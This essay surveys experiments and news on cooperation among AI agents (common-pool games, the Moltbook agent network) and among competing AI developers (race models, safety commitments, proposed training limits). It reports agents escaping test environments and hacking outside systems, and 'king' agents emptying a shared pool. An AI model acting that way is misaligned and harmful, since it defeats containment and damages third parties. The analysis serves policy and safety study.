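If voting is the obstacle, one option is to give a single agent more power. Borah tested a version in which the powerful agent controls how much it takes, but not the law. In the first variant, a "boss" faces the same $30 limit as the three others but moves last and sees what they took. In the second, a "king" moves last and may take everything that is left. In the third, the king also announces the size of the pool and may lie about it. Compared with the game among equals, the share of runs across 11 models that lasted all 12 rounds fell by 35% with the boss, 73% with the king and 87% with the king who could lie.

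A king that empties the pool also lowers its own total score. If the three others take $15 each, $75 is left. If the king also takes $15, it earns 20 points and the pool refills completely, so it can earn 240 points over 12 rounds. If it takes all $75, it earns 25 points and the game ends. Yet kings running GPT-4o-mini took an average of 96% of what was left, and their pools lasted one round. Kings running GPT-4o took 30% on average, and their pools lasted all 12 rounds in every run.

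In a separate test, all six models, including GPT-4o-mini, preferred the sustainable strategy to an immediate grab at least 92% of the time, so ignorance of the better plan doesn't explain the difference. They did not reliably follow that plan when given the chance to take everything. The other agents in the game could not remove or fine a king, so concentrating power made the outcome depend on one agent's restraint.

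### A social network for agents

Moltbook lets researchers observe agents outside such games. It opened on 27 January 2026 and works like the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on its owner's behalf. At regular intervals (every 30 minutes since early February), an agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and carries it out. The site's feed is a kind of commons, because any agent can add to it and every extra post competes for the same attention.

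Manik and Wang (2026) report in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* that agents on the platform police one another. They analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments, and classed 18.4% of the posts as likely to prompt other agents to act. Comments under these posts were more likely to contain a warning than comments under other posts. Manik and Wang interpret this as social regulation that emerged without human oversight.

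The method can't support that conclusion. Manik and Wang identified instructions by searching for words that included "do", "use" and "should", so a post asking what an agent should call itself would count as one. They identified warnings by words such as "unsafe" and "risky", so a comment that agreed with a post about unsafe software could count as a warning against the post. Posts about computer security are likely to contain commands and to attract comments about risk, which could produce the whole pattern without any policing. Manik and Wang call the difference significant but give no statistical test in their results. They also had no data on whether any agent followed an instruction or heeded a warning.

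### Little sign of policing

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, reached the opposite conclusion. It examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days and found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. Agents can downvote a bad comment without penalty, but the 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes. The ten authors who posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

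The agents had few relationships they could threaten to end. Only 3.3% of their connections were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms, and 91% of the agents that posted never commented under their own posts. Retaliation and reputation both require agents to notice and respond to what others do.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents adapt to their community. It measured whether an agent's later posts moved closer in meaning to its own most popular posts, or to posts it had commented on. Neither happened more than expected by chance. Agents that don't respond to approval are unlikely to change their behaviour because others disapprove.

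*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence of norms than Manik and Wang do. In February, automated posts that created units of a digital token flooded Moltbook and made up 96% of all posts on one day. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about the flood in communities devoted to other subjects, and 305 were complaints. Some of these came from communities that the flood had not reached. This suggests that some agents, or their owners, had an idea of what the site was for and objected when others ignored it.

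However, there were nearly 600,000 token posts, about 2,000 for every complaint, and Feng and colleagues do not show that complaining stopped any of them. Complaints alone would not have protected much of the water that Ostrom's irrigators shared.

Feng and colleagues also report that popular agents wrote more after their most successful post. This conflicts less with Li and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because the two studies mostly measured different things. An agent can post more often without changing what it writes about. The increase also might not be a response to votes. If posts attracted the most votes during the early rush, many agents would have had their greatest success near the start and written most of their posts after it anyway.

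### Moltbook has a regulator

The company that runs Moltbook can change what agents do much more easily than other agents can. On 8 February it limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the average number of actions on an agent's first day fell from 33 to 4. General advice to upvote good posts had little visible effect, and after upvoting became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

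The evidence is mixed on Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that hard limits work and soft guidance doesn't. Daily posts fell by 48% after a redesigned checklist told agents not to post just because time had passed, although this was only guidance. After a ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community, such posts there fell by 83%. But total posting was falling too, so their share of that community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, and it later rose above 50%. The company often changed several things at once, so it is hard to attribute an effect to any one of them.

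These results still show that Moltbook can't be treated as a society without a regulator, because a party outside the conversation writes the rules and can enforce some of them by blocking posts. If agents there ever did behave well, researchers would have to work carefully to find out whether the agents were following one another or the checklist.

### Who is posting?

People may also be responsible for some of what looks like agent behaviour. Owners write their agents' instructions, so a complaint about spam may reflect an owner's opinion. The security firm Wiz traced Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents to about 17,000 people. It also found that the site had no way to check whether an account acted on its own, so a warning that impressed Manik and Wang could have come from a person.

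Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 owner accounts on the social network X, almost all with a single agent, which seems to contradict Wiz. But 71% of those accounts had no picture or description, and the typical one had no followers. One person could have set up many of them, so the number of accounts doesn't establish how many people were involved.

The longest study is *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, in which De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) followed about 185,000 active agents until October 2026. They found several patterns familiar from human sites, such as a few posts attracting most of the comments and interest in a post fading at a similar rate. But a discussion ten times as long gets about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, and only about six times as many on Moltbook. These patterns describe how attention spreads, but they don't show that agents share norms, since automated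 replies to whatever tops the feed might produce similar curves.

The Moltbook data show that agents rarely used the means of policing available to them, but can't show that agents are incapable of it. Most agents lost nothing when spam filled the feed, and their checklists seldom included an instruction to object.

### Ostrom's conditions

Ostrom's design principles help explain why these groups did badly, because most of them lacked several of the conditions that long-lived commons share.

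| Setting | Known members? | Who makes the rules? | How can agents punish one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy reserve | Yes | The researchers | They can't |
| Gupta and colleagues' fishery | Yes | The agents, by vote | By paying to do so |
| GovSim-SelfGovern | Yes | The agents, by vote | Through laws that run automatically |
| Borah's pool with a king | Yes | The researchers | They can't |
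| Moltbook | No, newcomers can keep joining | Mostly the company | With downvotes and complaints |

The energy reserve is close to an open-access resource, except that its group of users is fixed. Nobody could propose a limit or tell who had exceeded it, so its failure is weak evidence of what agents would do with better institutions. The king's pool has no check on its most powerful member, whereas Valencia's farmers elected their chief officer, who had to farm on the same canal.

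GovSim-SelfGovern comes closest to Ostrom's conditions, so its failure under scarcity is the most informative. Its agents could make rules to suit their lake and see them carried out. But a farmer in Törbel who had to leave a cow in the valley still had a garden and a grain plot, while an agent that lost its place in the lake had nothing else. The treasury provided some of the security that the farmer got from his other land. Ostrom's principles describe how to share a resource that can support its users, and they are less useful when it can't.

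Automatic enforcement also made the agents' task easier than a village's. As with the contracts in CoopEval, the software carried out whatever the agents agreed, so nobody had to watch for offenders or risk a quarrel by fining one. GovSim-SelfGovern therefore tests whether agents can make good rules, but not whether they would enforce them. Gupta and colleagues' agents did have to give up some of their own payoff to punish others, but nobody has shown how much the punishment contributed to the results. The energy and king experiments also used groups of copies of a single model, whereas rival companies would bring different models with conflicting instructions.

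The greatest difference from Ostrom's villages may be how long participants expect to stay. Farmers in Törbel and Valencia looked after land they expected their grandchildren to use. Of the Moltbook agents that posted or commented at least five times, 93% had stopped before the end of the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied.

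## Can competing AI developers keep safety standards without a regulator?

The companies that build the most advanced AI models are likely to deal with one another for longer than the agents on Moltbook did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have competed for years, and each can study every model the others release. But testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time, so a company that skips the tests can release sooner, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company.

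### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

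Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = µ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1:

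| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually means more risk, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety. Halving the enmity between five uninformed teams reduces the risk from 60% to 20%. Knowledge of rivals' progress raises the risk, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

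As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own skill. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

The model has a single race and no way for developers to make or enforce an agreement. It therefore describes the temptation to lower safety standards well, but it can't show whether developers could resist it together.

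### Promises with penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, added promises. Two developers work safely or unsafely towards a large prize, which they share if they finish together. In the main example, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast but may end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Suppose the risk of disaster is 60%. If we ignore small running costs and count each developer's return as 1 when both work safely, the returns are:

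| | Developer 2 works safely | Developer 2 works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 works safely | 1, 1 | 0, 1.2 |
| Developer 1 works unsafely | 1.2, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

When the risk of disaster is below 33%, both developers do better by working unsafely, because the extra speed makes up for the disasters. Between 33% and 67% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would do better if both worked safely, but each gains by working unsafely whatever the other does. Between 67% and 78% it is a stag hunt, in which each does best by matching the other. Unsafe work is risk dominant in this range, meaning it is the better choice for a developer who thinks the other is equally likely to work safely or unsafely. Above 78%, developers learn to work safely without penalties.

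Han and colleagues first let developers punish all unsafe work by slowing the offender down, which also slowed the punisher somewhat. When punishment slowed the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppressed risk-taking below the 33% line, where developers benefited from taking risks. When it slowed both equally, unsafe work remained common in much of the dilemma range.

In the next version of the model, the promise was voluntary. It took effect only if both developers signed, and only a signatory who broke it faced punishment. The most successful strategy in the lower part of the dilemma range was to sign, work safely with other signatories, punish cheats and work unsafely against anyone who refused to sign. Refusing therefore brought no advantage. At low risk, developers declined to sign and innovated freely. If punishment was inefficient, some developers signed and cheated.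 Punishment by an outside institution that acted only on broken promises worked about as well as punishment by the developers themselves.

This is a good argument for targeted penalties but a weaker one against general safety rules. The model counts only the developers' gains, so a 30% risk of disaster can look like harmless innovation. If each disaster also did outsiders as much harm as the prize was worth, unsafe work would be beneficial only if the risk were below 17%. Developers in the model can also see whether a partner is working safely, which is hard in a real laboratory.

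### Does competition reward safety?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that companies can make the dilemma less severe. They identify five things that make cooperation more attractive: more trust that others will cooperate, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating when others defect, a smaller gain from defecting when others cooperate, and a worse result when everyone defects.

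In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose the prospect of lawsuits cuts the defector's payoff to 1.5, and customers who value safety raise the cooperator's to 0.5. Cooperating is then better if the other company is more than 50% likely to cooperate. If companies also realise that a careless race would damage them all, so that mutual defection is worth 0.7 instead of 1, the threshold drops to about 29%. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting false beliefs about risks and rivals, sharing safety research, opening development to oversight and rewarding companies that meet standards.

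Customers can reward safety by avoiding products they know to be dangerous, and a scandal hurts sales. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's long-standing aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Being first may also bring less advantage than the race models assume, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

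Buyers have trouble judging a complex model, and many of the possible victims aren't buyers. A bank will pay for a model that keeps the bank's data private, but has little reason to pay more for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a power grid. Lawsuits deter a company less if the damage would exceed what it could pay. Askell and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and think that regulation, liability and customers together make it too costly for drug companies to race to the bottom on safety.

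Amodei now thinks investing in safety is not enough, and that companies must also improve their models more slowly. The market is unlikely to reward a slowdown, because customers gain little from waiting for a better model. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but questions whether the industry should police itself. He also observes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when Amodei called for a slowdown. This gives rivals a reason to suspect that a slowdown would preserve Anthropic's lead, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

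### What the companies promised

Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The companies' own policies usually take an if-then form. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. These policies can work only if tests reliably show whether a model has those abilities.

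Some policies also set out how a developer can respond if a rival doesn't follow the same standard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Relaxing requirements in response is a form of reciprocity, but like the hotels' threat to stop treating their sewage, it puts the public at greater risk and does little harm to the developer that broke the standard.

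Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The February 2026 version dropped this unilateral commitment. Anthropic reasoned that pausing alone while less careful developers continued might not make the world safer. Every other developer can reason the same way, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Two of OpenAI's older promises have also proved weak. In 2018 it promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and assist it. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it was still competing in December 2026. In 2023 it promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team responsible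 for this research never received that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

Companies have sometimes accepted a competitive disadvantage, though. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that two OpenAI leaders said the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost". They named no outside party that had checked this. The pause also came after serious failures. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a newspaper report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

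The Chinese company Moonshot is a more measurable example. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model still scored far above its predecessor's 33%. This shows that a competitor will accept a modest loss of capability to limit misuse, but it is little evidence of whether one would give up its competitive position.

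On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Basu, the one-page document calls for four layers of checks, including outside evaluations and independent board-level supervision. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The accord gives the companies a shared expectation, but its standards are voluntary. In Han and colleagues' model, promises kept cheats out only when backed by effective penalties.

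### Agreeing on where to stop

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), written by OpenAI's chief scientist and published in November 2026, makes a more specific proposal. It suggests tracking a model's loss after pretraining, the first main stage of training. Loss measures how well the model predicts text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Developers would agree not to let loss fall below a first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

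OpenAI published these figures even though they help competitors gauge its progress. Anthropic responded by releasing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed work on shared measures but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One problem is that companies' losses are hard to compare, because each company measures loss on its own private code and their models divide text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more pieces, which lowers the loss per piece. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. A model that splits the passage into 120 pieces has a loss of 1.0 per piece, and one that splits it into 160 has a loss of 0.75. A common limit of 0.8 per piece would stop only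 the second model.

Companies could also stay below a limit on pretraining and put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan warns that this may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, so a limit on loss alone would have treated them the same, even though GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's index of capability and o1 scores 142.5.

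These are problems with the measure, and companies that trusted one another could probably find a better one. Exchanging the data is a small act of cooperation that can build that trust. Armstrong and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about sharing it, because developers who see that a race is close may cut more corners. But developers already learn a lot from their rivals' products, and an agreement to stop is of little use if nobody can tell who has kept it.

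### Checking a slowdown

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log how they use their computing power and publish the totals. In their example, a company that slows down cuts the share it spends on improving its models from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. They concede that the basic version has too many loopholes to verify a slowdown. With stronger auditing, they think the error could fall to about 6%, small enough to detect a cut as large as the one in their example.

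Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says they will have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and will report incidents and check safety practices. A rival that trusted the evaluators would not need to see Anthropic's secrets to judge its safety practices.

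METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR, an independent evaluator, could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate in a race, but removing the evidence leaves rivals with little to check.

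### Rules from outside

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Losing the European market could cost it far more, and it can't avoid that threat by moving its headquarters. California and Brussels were able to spread their product rules for the same reason.

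The Commission's authority over work inside laboratories is less certain. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the law will be weakest before a model reaches the market, when a company racing for a lead may take its greatest risks.

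No regulator has authority over both the United States and China. Before the EU's new powers took effect, Chatham House, a British think tank, argued that neither country would accept an enforceable agreement. It said the US saw no reason to constrain its own industry by treaty, and China would not give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes.

Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. After a meeting in November, President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. An incident channel is useful even between rivals, because both gain if neither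 mistakes an accident for an attack. Limits on development would need inspection, which the talks have not settled.

### Few players, but little time

The leading American developers are few and well known, and they compete with each other repeatedly. Unlike a trader on a website, none of them can break a promise and return under a new name. These conditions favour cooperation, but Chinese developers did not sign the White House accord and could take customers from companies that slow down.

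Hidden cheating weakens the threat of retaliation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation requires a continuation probability of at least 0.5 if each player sees a defection at once. If a defection can go unnoticed for four rounds, the minimum rises to about 0.84. An industry body with inspectors can help, but it may still need the backing of a regulator. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's inspection body with a less successful programme in the chemical industry. They suggest that the nuclear body may have done better because a government regulator could monitor it and impose real penalties.

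A large enough prize for defecting makes cooperation harder to sustain, much as hidden cheating does. If defecting alone paid 10 instead of 3, because it secured a lasting lead, the continuation probability would have to be at least 0.89 even with perfect detection. A developer that expected to win outright in the next round would have no reason to fear later retaliation.

That point may never come, since AI development could remain a race without a finish. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months instead of nearly three years, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit and arrange the inspections.
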